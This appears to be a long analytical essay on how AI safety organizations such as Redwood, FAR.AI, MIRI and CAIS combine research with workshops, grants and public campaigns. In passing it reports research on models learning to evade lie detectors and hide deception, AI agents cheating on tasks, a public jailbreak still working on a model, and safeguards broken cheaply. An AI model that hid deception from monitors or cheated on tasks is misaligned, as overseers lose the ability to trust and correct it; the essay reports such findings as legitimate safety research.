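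It is harder to tell whether Redwood ended its programmes because of evidence. It lost confidence in interpretability and did not repeat REMIX, as the discipline view predicts. But Redwood has not given this as the reason, and it also had to save money because it never received a grant that the FTX Future Fund had promised. MLAB fits the prediction less well. Participants liked it, Redwood hired from it and Shlegeris still thinks it went well, so poor results were probably not why it ended. Running bootcamps may have taken too much of a small team's time.

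Constellation's independence comes close to testing whether research and field-building need to share an organization. Redwood has since concentrated on overseeing AI systems that may be working against their users, and Shlegeris thinks its first project on this went unusually quickly and well. He does not really know why and suspects the team was lucky, so it would be wrong to credit the separation. But Redwood evidently did not need to run an office or a bootcamp to do its research. Constellation's fellowships have also continued, and Redwood has hired from them. The fellows still work in the same building as many researchers, including some from Redwood, so they may get most of the benefits of in-house research.

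## FAR.AI's workshops and grants

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022. Unlike Redwood, which mostly trained beginners, it mostly tries to interest people who are already good researchers, through events and grants. It also has a research team that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. An early result was a simple strategy that consistently beats Go programs stronger than any human player. Much of the team's later work has been finding similar weaknesses in the safeguards of language models.

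Of the four organizations, FAR.AI has the most explicit theory of how research and field-building fit together. It describes a pipeline with five parts:

1. Foundational research. FAR.AI's staff look for new solutions to technical safety problems.
2. Field-building. Workshops and grants build a wider research field around the resulting ideas.
3. Applied research. FAR.AI takes the best ideas from that field and tests them on prototypes nearly as large as the leading models.
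4. Adoption. It tests companies' models before release, advises the companies, helps governments build technical expertise and brings decision makers together.
5. Incentives. It publishes comparisons of how safe different models are, and advises governments, so that companies have more reason to invest in safety.

A supporter of the discipline view could cite FAR.AI as a strong example, because the people who started a line of research also decide which workshops to hold, outsiders criticize and improve the ideas, and FAR.AI then has to find out whether any of them work. A sceptic could describe the same steps as FAR.AI popularizing its own idea at events that other people pay for, advising governments to adopt it, and ranking companies by how well they comply.

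The two descriptions differ mainly in where the ideas in the third step come from. The events correct FAR.AI's research if outsiders' ideas sometimes replace its own, but they are promotion if outsiders only elaborate on what FAR.AI already believed.

*What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), from the organization's second year, describes research, a shared office and field-building as three separate pillars rather than a pipeline. FAR.AI helped other groups because its own researchers had too little time to develop every promising agenda, and it ran workshops because the field needed more people. Both reasons are sensible, but neither requires the workshops to be closely related to FAR.AI's research.

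### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's main events are the Alignment Workshops, one- or two-day meetings often held just before a big machine learning conference. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first one, in San Francisco in February 2023, according to the *alignment workshop talks* they later put online. Eighty machine learning researchers came. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave the opening remarks, and Hendrycks of CAIS surveyed directions for safety research. FAR.AI now lists the event as the first in its series, but its page on the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* credits the companies and universities.

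FAR.AI had taken over by the second workshop, held in New Orleans in December 2023. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) lists FAR.AI as the host and 149 participants. Nobody seems to have explained the handover publicly, but researchers with full-time jobs at AI companies probably did not want to organize a conference every year.

Workshops followed in Vienna and Santa Cruz in 2024, and in Singapore and San Diego in 2025. The London workshop in March 2026 had more than 200 participants, and the Seoul workshop in July had nearly 200. The largest was in San Diego, with over 300. FAR.AI decides how many people to invite, so attendance reflects its plans more than demand.

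Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant. The grant may not have covered the full cost, and this figure excludes two days of 149 researchers' time. If one participant in fifty did an extra year of safety research as a result, the grant bought three years of research at about $55,000 each, close to the cost of a PhD student's year in CAIS's models. If it was one in five hundred, each year of research cost ten times as much. FAR.AI has not published anything that would help choose between these figures.

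In April 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $1.8 million over two years for FAR Futures, the part of FAR.AI that runs events and outreach (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*).

### Getting in, and what participants do there

Applicants fill in a form about their experience, what they hope to get from the workshop and whom they would like to meet. One London participant, a former physicist new to AI safety who was on a fellowship in Cambridge, described the process in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026). FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied.

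Attendees could use an app to see who was coming and arrange private meetings, and the writer had three or four a day. The writer's project was about how to tell whether "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, has removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from showing it. The writer asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, the signals inside it as it processes a particular input, rather than its weights, which stay the same for every input. Several responded by asking what exactly the writer was trying to find out, which the writer found more useful than an answer.

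Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticized the project as if reviewing a paper. Over coffee, someone else suggested a collaboration after the fellowship.

This is a believable account of how a workshop can help, but it is one person's experience, written within weeks of the event, and the collaboration was only a possibility. The writer found the conversations more valuable than the talks, and did not identify any of the people in those conversations as FAR.AI staff. If attendees typically get more from conversations than from talks, FAR.AI's most important decision is whom to invite.

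Outsiders can't easily find out what else happens at the workshops. The Seoul workshop was off the record by default, according to its event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, although speakers in the main room could choose otherwise. Such a rule helps people from rival companies talk freely. FAR.AI publishes recordings of many talks, but the London participant valued the talks less than the rest of the event.

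### Whose research is on the programme

FAR.AI's staff give few of the talks at its workshops, which suggests that the workshops don't mainly promote its own research. The table counts the speakers, panellists and moderators whom FAR.AI named in its lists or accounts of four workshops.

| Workshop | Participants | People named | From FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, December 2023 | 149 | 35 | at least 1 |
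| San Diego, December 2025 | over 300 | 37 | 2 |
| London, March 2026 | over 200 | 34 | 2 |
| Seoul, July 2026 | nearly 200 | 26 | 3 |

The speaker list for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop gives no affiliations, so the count of FAR.AI speakers there is a minimum. At the other three workshops, 7 of the 97 speakers were FAR.AI staff, while Google DeepMind had eight in London alone. But Gleave opened the San Diego and London workshops and sat on the first panel in Seoul, so FAR.AI's influence over how each of these events began was greater than its share of speakers.

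The workshops' subjects have moved closer to FAR.AI's own work since the New Orleans event. In 2023 FAR.AI published papers on Go programs, ways of teaching AI systems what people want, and making neural networks easier to interpret. Hardly any of the New Orleans programme depended on FAR.AI's published work. It included robustness and interpretability, but also watermarks for AI-written text, collusion between AI agents and a national registry of AI models.

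The overlap between FAR.AI's research and its workshops was easier to see in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). FAR.AI had recently published work on AI persuasion, and Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI gave a talk on it. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind used FAR.AI's *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the previous month of how models learn to evade lie detectors. Three of the 34 people named, including these two, either worked for FAR.AI or presented its results. Most of the others had little to do with its papers. One speaker used 1970s research on teaching language to apes to argue that current studies of scheming by AI systems, which others on the programme were doing, may be circular.

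Gleave argued at the start of the event that the field already had practical safety tools and was largely failing to use them. His examples included probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Heimersheim's talk on lie detectors showed that training a model against such detectors can backfire. Both claims can be true, since a probe may work well on a model that has never learned to evade it. FAR.AI would probably have left out Heimersheim's talk if the event had been meant only to advertise its methods.

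Four months later, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI explained the same result in Seoul. Increasing the penalty for deception mostly taught the model to hide its deception, although at some settings the penalty did produce honest work. In another talk, Pelrine reported that an old public jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, still worked on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. FAR.AI had published its tests of that model less than two months earlier, so its findings evidently reach participants faster than they would through most courses.

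#### Standards, and then a standard

The sceptics' best evidence is the order of events in the summer of 2026. Gleave had argued in London that the main obstacle to cooperation on safety was the lack of a shared standard. In Seoul he called for a technical standard that would make an AI system safe with more than 99% confidence. FAR.AI's account of that day, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), found a common demand for reliable measurements and enforceable standards in talks on subjects as different as the geometry of neural networks and the popularity of Chinese models. FAR.AI published the account on 28 July and the next day launched the AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of models' safeguards, and its own Minimal Standard for Safeguards.

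Although this looks a lot like building a field to promote an idea, some of the other speakers had made the same demand for their own reasons. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton compared AI with aviation and nuclear engineering, where nobody certifies a system on a single measure of accuracy. The head of South Korea's AI safety institute wanted more agreement on what should trigger a compulsory safety test. FAR.AI also built its standard from defences that AI developers already used rather than from its own inventions.

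Relying on the goodwill of its workshop guests does not seem to have made FAR.AI reluctant to publish research that embarrasses them, at least in Google's case. In February, FAR.AI reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people of harmful ideas. Eight Google DeepMind researchers spoke at its London workshop the following month. According to FAR.AI's *News*, two of the first four models later tested for the leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each broken for under $300.

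### What the workshops have led to

In April 2024, FAR.AI held a meeting in Berkeley for scientists who wanted AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees. According to its *Past Events* page, the meeting led to a position paper. That paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), appeared the next month, with authors from FAR.AI, Berkeley, MIT and many other institutions. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, much as the builders of other critical infrastructure do. The approaches it describes combine a model of how the world works, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets that standard.

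In December 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave the New Orleans keynote on quantitative safety guarantees, and Max Tegmark of MIT spoke there on provably safe AI. The Berkeley workshop followed in April 2024, then the paper, and in July guaranteed safe AI was one of the topics in Vienna.

FAR.AI itself says the scientists had independently reached similar conclusions before they met. A long paper that appears within weeks of a workshop probably also draws on earlier drafts or discussions. The workshop may therefore have been useful only for helping the group agree on a name and finish writing.

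In this case, FAR.AI's events spread an idea that others had developed. FAR.AI's own researchers mostly try to break AI systems, not to prove them safe. This is evidence against the charge of self-promotion, but also against the pipeline as a description of how FAR.AI works.

At the Seoul workshop, Jesse Hoogland also announced the launch of Resolution, his new organization, which aims to use formal theory to make automated safety research more reliable. The announcement was good publicity, but it does not show that the workshop helped create the organization.

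FAR.AI does not appear to have published a survey of participants, but it does publish testimonials. On its *Events* page, Brad Knox of the University of Texas calls the workshop the most productive academic event he has attended for the time it took, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind says it is becoming her favourite event in alignment. Bengio also praises FAR.AI's conferences. All three had given talks in New Orleans. People chosen as speakers are likely to enjoy an event, and an organization will naturally display its most flattering comments. Even a fair sample of opinions would show only whether people liked the workshop, not whether they did anything differently afterwards.

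FAR.AI could probably use data from the app that arranges private meetings to learn more about the meetings' effects. It could compare pairs who met with pairs who tried to meet but could not find a time, and check public records to see which of them later wrote papers together. Participants would have to agree to this, and publication records would miss some benefits, but the study would cost little compared with another workshop.

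On its *Support our mission* page, FAR.AI offers to discuss with donors what their money would achieve that might not happen otherwise. Outsiders can't check answers given in private for mistakes, as they could with the much-criticized answers CAIS published to the same question.

### Policy conferences and the European contract

FAR.AI also runs a series for policymakers, Technical Innovations for AI Policy. More than 150 people came to the first conference, in Washington in the early summer of 2025. FAR.AI organized it with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. FAR.AI's press release, in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), lists six keynote speakers, none from FAR.AI and two of them serving politicians. They discussed export controls on chips, electricity for data centres and a proposal to make chips report their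 location so that smugglers could not hide them.

FAR.AI's research on jailbreaks is little help in judging export controls, so the think tanks probably supplied much of the relevant knowledge for this conference. Over 200 people attended the second conference, in March 2026. FAR.AI plans a third in Washington in April 2027 and the first European one in Brussels in February 2027, six months after the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act.

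By the time of the Brussels conference, FAR.AI will have been working for the AI Office for about a year. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it announced a three-year contract to study whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It leads a consortium with SecureBio, which specializes in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The consortium will develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards, brief officials on new developments and hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how such harm could happen. FAR.AI will also do some of the testing for harmful manipulation, which is a separate part of the tender.

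SecureBio (2026) confirmed FAR.AI's role. The whole tender was worth €9 million across six lots (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025), so the consortium will get only part of that sum.

This work requires people who can test models, so an events company could not have won it. It is the clearest benefit of having a research team, though it helps FAR.AI's policy influence rather than its field-building. The contract also means that FAR.AI will host a conference for European officials while some of them are its clients. Two AI Office staff spoke in London a month after FAR.AI announced the contract. This isn't improper, but a researcher who thought the AI Office was using the wrong tests might wonder how welcome a talk saying so would be.

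### The office and the grants

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023. By the end of that year it had about 40 members, including staff of FAR.AI, MATS and the research group AI Impacts. It holds a weekly seminar that people can also watch online. Visitors can work there free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover running costs. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave it $1.7 million over three years, so fees have probably not covered all of those costs. Like Constellation, the office brings researchers from different groups into regular contact. This could improve FAR.AI's research as well as theirs, but FAR.AI does not seem to have published any record of whether it has.

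FAR.AI says on its *Programs* page that a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, pays for its grants to academics and independent researchers. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* confirms the figure, reproducing the funder's description of a $12 million award from June 2024 for this purpose. FAR.AI has not said how much of the money it has given out.

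FAR.AI lists four current grants. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is building automated attacks to test language models. Ashwinee Panda at Maryland works on making safety training harder to undo, and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich studies several ways AI systems fail under attack.

All four projects are close to FAR.AI's own research, much closer than most workshop talks. Its staff should be good at judging them, because they know what people have already tried and which problems are harder than they look. But a promising proposal in a field outside FAR.AI's research may have little chance. FAR.AI is short of researchers' time, as Redwood was, and has too little capacity to evaluate open applications, so experts with a strong record have to nominate candidates. This saves some time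 but favours people whom established researchers already know.

### The five signs at FAR.AI

FAR.AI's researchers speak at its events, but outsiders give more than 90% of the talks, and two professors from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China formed the Seoul programme committee. In 2023 a three-person operations team handled event production. FAR.AI has since hired specialist programme and event managers, according to its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*. It has not explained how much its researchers help choose participants. An organization with no research team could bring in most of the same speakers.

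There is better evidence that research affects what the events cover. In June 2025 FAR.AI published a paper on whether lie detectors make AI systems more honest or only better at deceiving. The following February it held a workshop on deception for about 25 researchers in San Francisco. It then presented its newest results, including reasons for caution about its own approach, to much larger audiences in London and Seoul. This is stronger evidence than anything CAIS has published, although FAR.AI, like Redwood with its bootcamps, was adding a subject it already worked on.

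Few participants seem to have joined FAR.AI's research so far, but most of them already have jobs. Its planned fellowships could change that. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced places for at least 20 fellows a year, some of whom may go on to permanent jobs. Recruitment was also one of the aims of the September 2026 workshop for academics near Boston. On its page for the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, FAR.AI wrote of creating a "durable pipeline" of talent.

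FAR.AI does not appear to have closed a programme because of poor results. It planned to increase the Alignment Workshops from two to three a year without publishing evidence of what the earlier ones had achieved.

FAR.AI's history is most relevant to whether research and outreach need to share an organization. The first Alignment Workshop attracted leading researchers before FAR.AI was involved. FAR.AI has run two conferences with Redwood on AI control, the usual name for Redwood's work on using untrustworthy AI systems safely. FAR.AI could therefore help build a field whose central ideas came from another organization.

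The Safe AI Forum, which holds meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, began as a FAR.AI project and became an independent nonprofit in 2025. Neither organization has reported that the separation harmed its work.

The main funder has also treated research and field-building separately. It paid for events, the office and grantmaking through separate awards, and in September 2025 it gave $28.7 million over three years mainly to expand the research team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. However, researchers organized the first workshop, and Redwood's researchers helped run the control conferences. These cases suggest that good events need researchers among their organizers, but not that the researchers and event staff need the same employer.

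## Public campaigning by research organizations: MIRI and the Center for AI Safety

FAR.AI invites people who can argue with its speakers. A researcher who hears a weak claim about lie detectors will probably notice and may say so. Most voters and lawmakers can't check claims about AI this way, so they depend much more on the knowledge and honesty of the people making them. An organization with its own researchers ought to be better at telling the public the truth, but research can also increase trust in a campaign without making it more accurate.

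CAIS has combined campaigning with research for most of its existence. MIRI made campaigning its priority only after losing faith in its research.

### How MIRI came to put campaigning first

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people interested in clear thinking and existential risk. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", mathematical research on what it means for a system to have goals, form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it shifted its main focus to a more engineering-heavy programme.

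The 2017 programme looked for a way to build AI that could be aligned, without relying on modern machine learning. MIRI kept most of the work secret. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because the work seemed too slow, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

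MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, so it did not stop for lack of money. It skipped its winter fundraiser because it had no firm plan to offer donors. Few organizations give up their main project while people are still willing to fund it. MIRI's decision is an example of the fourth of the five signs, closing a programme because of evidence, although the programme it closed was research rather than outreach.

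MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and found one in 2023. GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which made them think there was less time left. The public also took the danger more seriously than they had expected. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. CAIS published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, how likely they thought doomsday was.

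In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. That May, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

### Whether the failure justified the change

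MIRI had to judge both that technical research would be too slow and that a public campaign had a better chance. The failure of its own research is weak evidence that technical research in general would be too slow, because MIRI had tried one unusual approach and Soares could not tell why it had not worked. If the team had run the project badly, the failure would reveal little about what other researchers could do. MIRI was already pessimistic about most other groups' proposals in 2020, so the failure mainly removed the one approach it had been hopeful about.

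Secrecy may also have caused some of the slowness. Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team until 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed the research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, MIRI could have tried publishing more before it concluded that the work was too slow.

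One reader of the January strategy thought only 10 or 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. The field looked stuck until Einstein dropped the idea. The reader suggested that MIRI might likewise be treating its own concepts as the right ones and concluding from its lack of progress that nobody could solve the problem.

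The possibility of a sudden breakthrough is a good reason not to call alignment impossible, but it's a weaker reason to rely on solving it in time, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match humans in all areas, and the median estimate was nine years. Someone who believes that estimate could accept that breakthroughs can be sudden and still want governments to secure more time for solving alignment.

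Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, also dissented in a footnote to the strategy. She supported a short push on policy, but thought that in the longer run MIRI was better placed to do research than public communication. She thought the debate most lacked technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, that would persuade government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies. She considered these more useful than philosophical arguments for the public, and expected little regulation within one to three years.

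Her objection is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on any hope of solving alignment. She accepts that MIRI should try to influence policy, but argues that a research institute should do so through research. MIRI partly took this advice by building up a governance research team.

### The researchers who left

MIRI announced in June 2024 that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leadership considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

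Several readers of the newsletter MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong found this puzzling. One pointed out that the benefit of a pause is what people do with the extra time, so an organization campaigning for a pause should want the research to continue. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

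Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and have the resulting smarter people work on the problem. This makes a pause worthwhile even if today's researchers achieve nothing. But the same reader noted that those smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

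One person who had drafted an open letter against the decision changed their mind after talking to the team. They came to think the researchers would be healthier in an institution that believed in the work, where the researchers could choose their own topics and control their own budget. Another reader added that MIRI could now be more controversial without affecting how people saw the research.

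The split is an example of the fifth sign, whether research and outreach can be funded separately without loss. The research lost a good deal at first. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the decision process and then on grant applications, and he still had no funding more than a month after leaving. A new group applied for money on behalf of several former members but got relatively little. MIRI's campaign does not seem to have suffered. The research had benefited from belonging to a well-known institute with rich donors, as the shared-budget view would predict.

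One employee still considers the team a clear success because its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. This is consistent with the leadership's verdict, since research can be good and influential but still have little chance of making AI safe within a decade.

### The book and the research behind the campaign

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The book argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of its main ideas is that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Developers train a neural network until it performs well but don't design its inner workings, so they can't be sure what goals it has.

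MIRI's communications staff grew from two people at the start of 2024 to about seven by the end of 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI told donors that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI did not name the members and was raising money at the time, so this is weak evidence that the book changed policy. MIRI itself wrote that it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

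In a review of the book for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that MIRI was making the same argument even though the technology had changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking about systems that people programmed by hand, and he was sceptical of neural networks for years. The book is about neural networks trained on huge amounts of human writing, but it reaches the same conclusion. Collier thought that this training might give AI systems some human values, which would count against the argument.

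Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the argument never depended on the type of AI. He said that any system capable enough to end wars or invent treatments for ageing would be extremely hard to make safe, and even harder if nobody understood how it worked. He added that MIRI had predicted for years that AI systems would deceive people and exploit flaws in their instructions, and that they now do.

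Both sides of this exchange pose a problem for the discipline view. If the argument holds for every type of AI, in-house experiments on current systems can do little to correct MIRI's message. If the argument depends on how current systems work, as another commenter insisted, MIRI needs people who study them closely, and it now does little research of that kind. It has also chosen not to focus on demonstrating dangerous abilities, because others do this and because it expects that the worst abilities can't be shown until it is too late.

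MIRI can also check its claims through discussions with very technical audiences. It considers these important for "putting ourselves on trial", according to its communications strategy. One critic on LessWrong complained that MIRI ignores its strongest opponents and hardly argues with other researchers any more. Another reader thought MIRI had published more exchanges with critics than almost any comparable organization, and should now concentrate on policymakers.

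The Technical Governance Team's research has the closest connection to the campaign. The team has studied whether governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI, and what an international halt would look like. It worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on a draft treaty, published alongside the book, and later expanded it into a fuller international agreement. It has also commented on US standards and helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Advocates of a worldwide halt should be able to explain how to enforce one, and the team's work makes that explanation much more specific.

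The team's research could also weaken the campaign. If it found that countries could easily hide large computing clusters, the demand for a treaty would look much less realistic. But the team assumes that a halt is needed, so its research is a much better test of the proposed treaty than of the claim that everyone will die without a halt.

### One sentence and hundreds of signatures

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signers listed by CAIS include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

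The statement gives no evidence, probability or remedy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. CAIS had published research on catastrophic risks, but readers did not need to know this, because the signers gave CAIS and its campaign more authority than the research did.

A list of signers is good evidence that serious people hold a view, but it doesn't show how common the view is, because it leaves out those who disagree. A survey is better for that. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This supports the statement's claim that the risk deserves attention. It doesn't show that the researchers' estimates are right, since people who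 are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

### The Action Fund and California's SB 1047

In 2024 CAIS launched a separate organization for political work, the CAIS Action Fund. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps develop the bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million, requiring developers to test them before release and monitor them afterwards. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

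That year CAIS published 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test a model for knowledge useful in biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It also released HarmBench, a standard way to test models' safeguards. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes used HarmBench on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Lawmakers who doubted that anyone could test for such dangers could therefore look at these tests.

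CAIS also found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general ability, which implies that a developer could pass some compulsory tests without making its model any safer. CAIS's work therefore supported the claim that testing was possible better than the claim that a law requiring it would work. The threshold of 10^26 calculations matched one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and did not come from CAIS's experiments.

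The Action Fund's case to the governor also relied on how many people supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) counts more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, over 180 artists and several unions among the supporters. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office. The employees' support is the most informative, because they knew the technology and were backing rules that their own employers would have had to follow. The other figures are evidence that the bill was popular, which matters in a democracy but doesn't show that it was well designed.

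The Action Fund also lobbied Congress and takes some credit for $10 million in funding for the US AI Safety Institute. The institute had used CAIS's HarmBench test, so CAIS was helping to fund a user of its own research. Because CAIS had released the test publicly, it probably gained influence from this rather than money.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched a much more hostile campaign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Soares, now MIRI's president.

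CAIS made three more specific charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*. It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Making these charges did not require a research team, since all three concern the company's conduct and a journalist could check them against company documents and lobbying records. CAIS had published CheatBench, a test of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, seven weeks earlier, but the statement cites no measurements of Anthropic's models. CAIS also says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, so it is accusing Anthropic of something closer to hypocrisy than to having the most dangerous models.

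Many signers are famous for things other than AI, including three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the novelist Joanne Harris. This matters less than it would have in 2023, because judging whether a company broke a promise doesn't require much knowledge of neural networks. Hendrycks instead emphasized how much the signers disagree about everything else. Agreement is usually more convincing when it comes from opponents, and these signers range from people who want to stop AI to people who want to build it as fast as possible.

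But although the signers agree that Anthropic behaved badly, they may have signed for different reasons and may disagree about what it should have done. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Someone who dislikes regulation can read this as a complaint that the company wants rules that would hurt its competitors, whereas CAIS accused the company of wanting weaker safety laws.

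CAIS also described its own role inconsistently. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says that CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) said that CAIS had led it, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. The press release made the campaign look more spontaneous than it was. The inconsistency is small, but it is relevant because the statement's main complaint is that Anthropic presents itself misleadingly.

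### Outside interests and trust in the research

Critics have argued that Hendrycks's business interests conflict with his campaigning. He helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. While SB 1047 was before the legislature in 2024, the outlet Pirate Wires reported his role in the company and suggested that he could profit from a law requiring such tests. Hendrycks answered that he would give up his shares. He has also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar and no shares.

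Giving up the money answers the charge that he campaigned for profit, but he could still be biased, since an adviser may want the company to do well. xAI competes with Anthropic, and one of its founders, Igor Babuschkin, was among the prominent signers of the November statement. Many other signers have no connection to xAI, and whether the charges against Anthropic are true doesn't depend on who makes them. The connection is a better reason to ask why CAIS singled out Anthropic than to doubt what it said about the company.

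CAIS's research also has ties to business. Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on how countries should handle very powerful AI, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang know the industry and can get politicians to read a paper, but they also had a lot of money at stake in the policies this one discussed.

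The November campaign may have made CAIS's technical work harder to trust. If a future version of CheatBench ranks Anthropic's models badly, the company can reply that the testers had already campaigned against it. If it ranks them well, some signers may question their decision to sign. CAIS could reduce the problem by publishing its tests in full and letting outsiders run them, but it can do little about suspicions that it avoids certain questions. Hendrycks's general defence of combining the activities is that preventing extreme risks takes more than technical work. That is a good reason for someone to campaign, but not necessarily for the people who design the tests to do so.

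### Separate organizations and shared people

CAIS is an American charity that can receive tax-deductible donations, so it may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The Action Fund exists to lobby more freely. This separation prevents tax-deductible donations from paying for unlimited lobbying, but it does not keep researchers out of politics. CAIS launched its Washington operation and the Action Fund at the same event, with Hendrycks on the panel. Its review of 2024 presents the Action Fund's lobbying as part of CAIS's own work and gives no separate budget or staff numbers. CAIS itself issued the November statement, which is presumably allowed because the statement attacks a company and doesn't ask anyone to vote for a bill.

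MIRI has a simpler structure, operating as a single charity. It says the limits on lobbying restrict its policy work somewhat, so it cooperates with organizations that are freer to lobby. Separate teams handle communications and governance research. The change of strategy had little effect on total spending, which was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares, who once led the research, now count as communications staff. They know the old research very well, but will have to learn about most new results from people elsewhere.

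## Training programmes with no research team of their own: ARENA and MATS

Neither ARENA nor MATS employs a research team, so both have always had to learn about new results from people elsewhere. If in-house research is what keeps training useful, they should either do worse than organizations like Redwood or have found a substitute. Both have tried to find one by involving working researchers, who write and teach parts of ARENA's course and choose and supervise the participants at MATS.

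### What ARENA kept from MLAB, and what it changed

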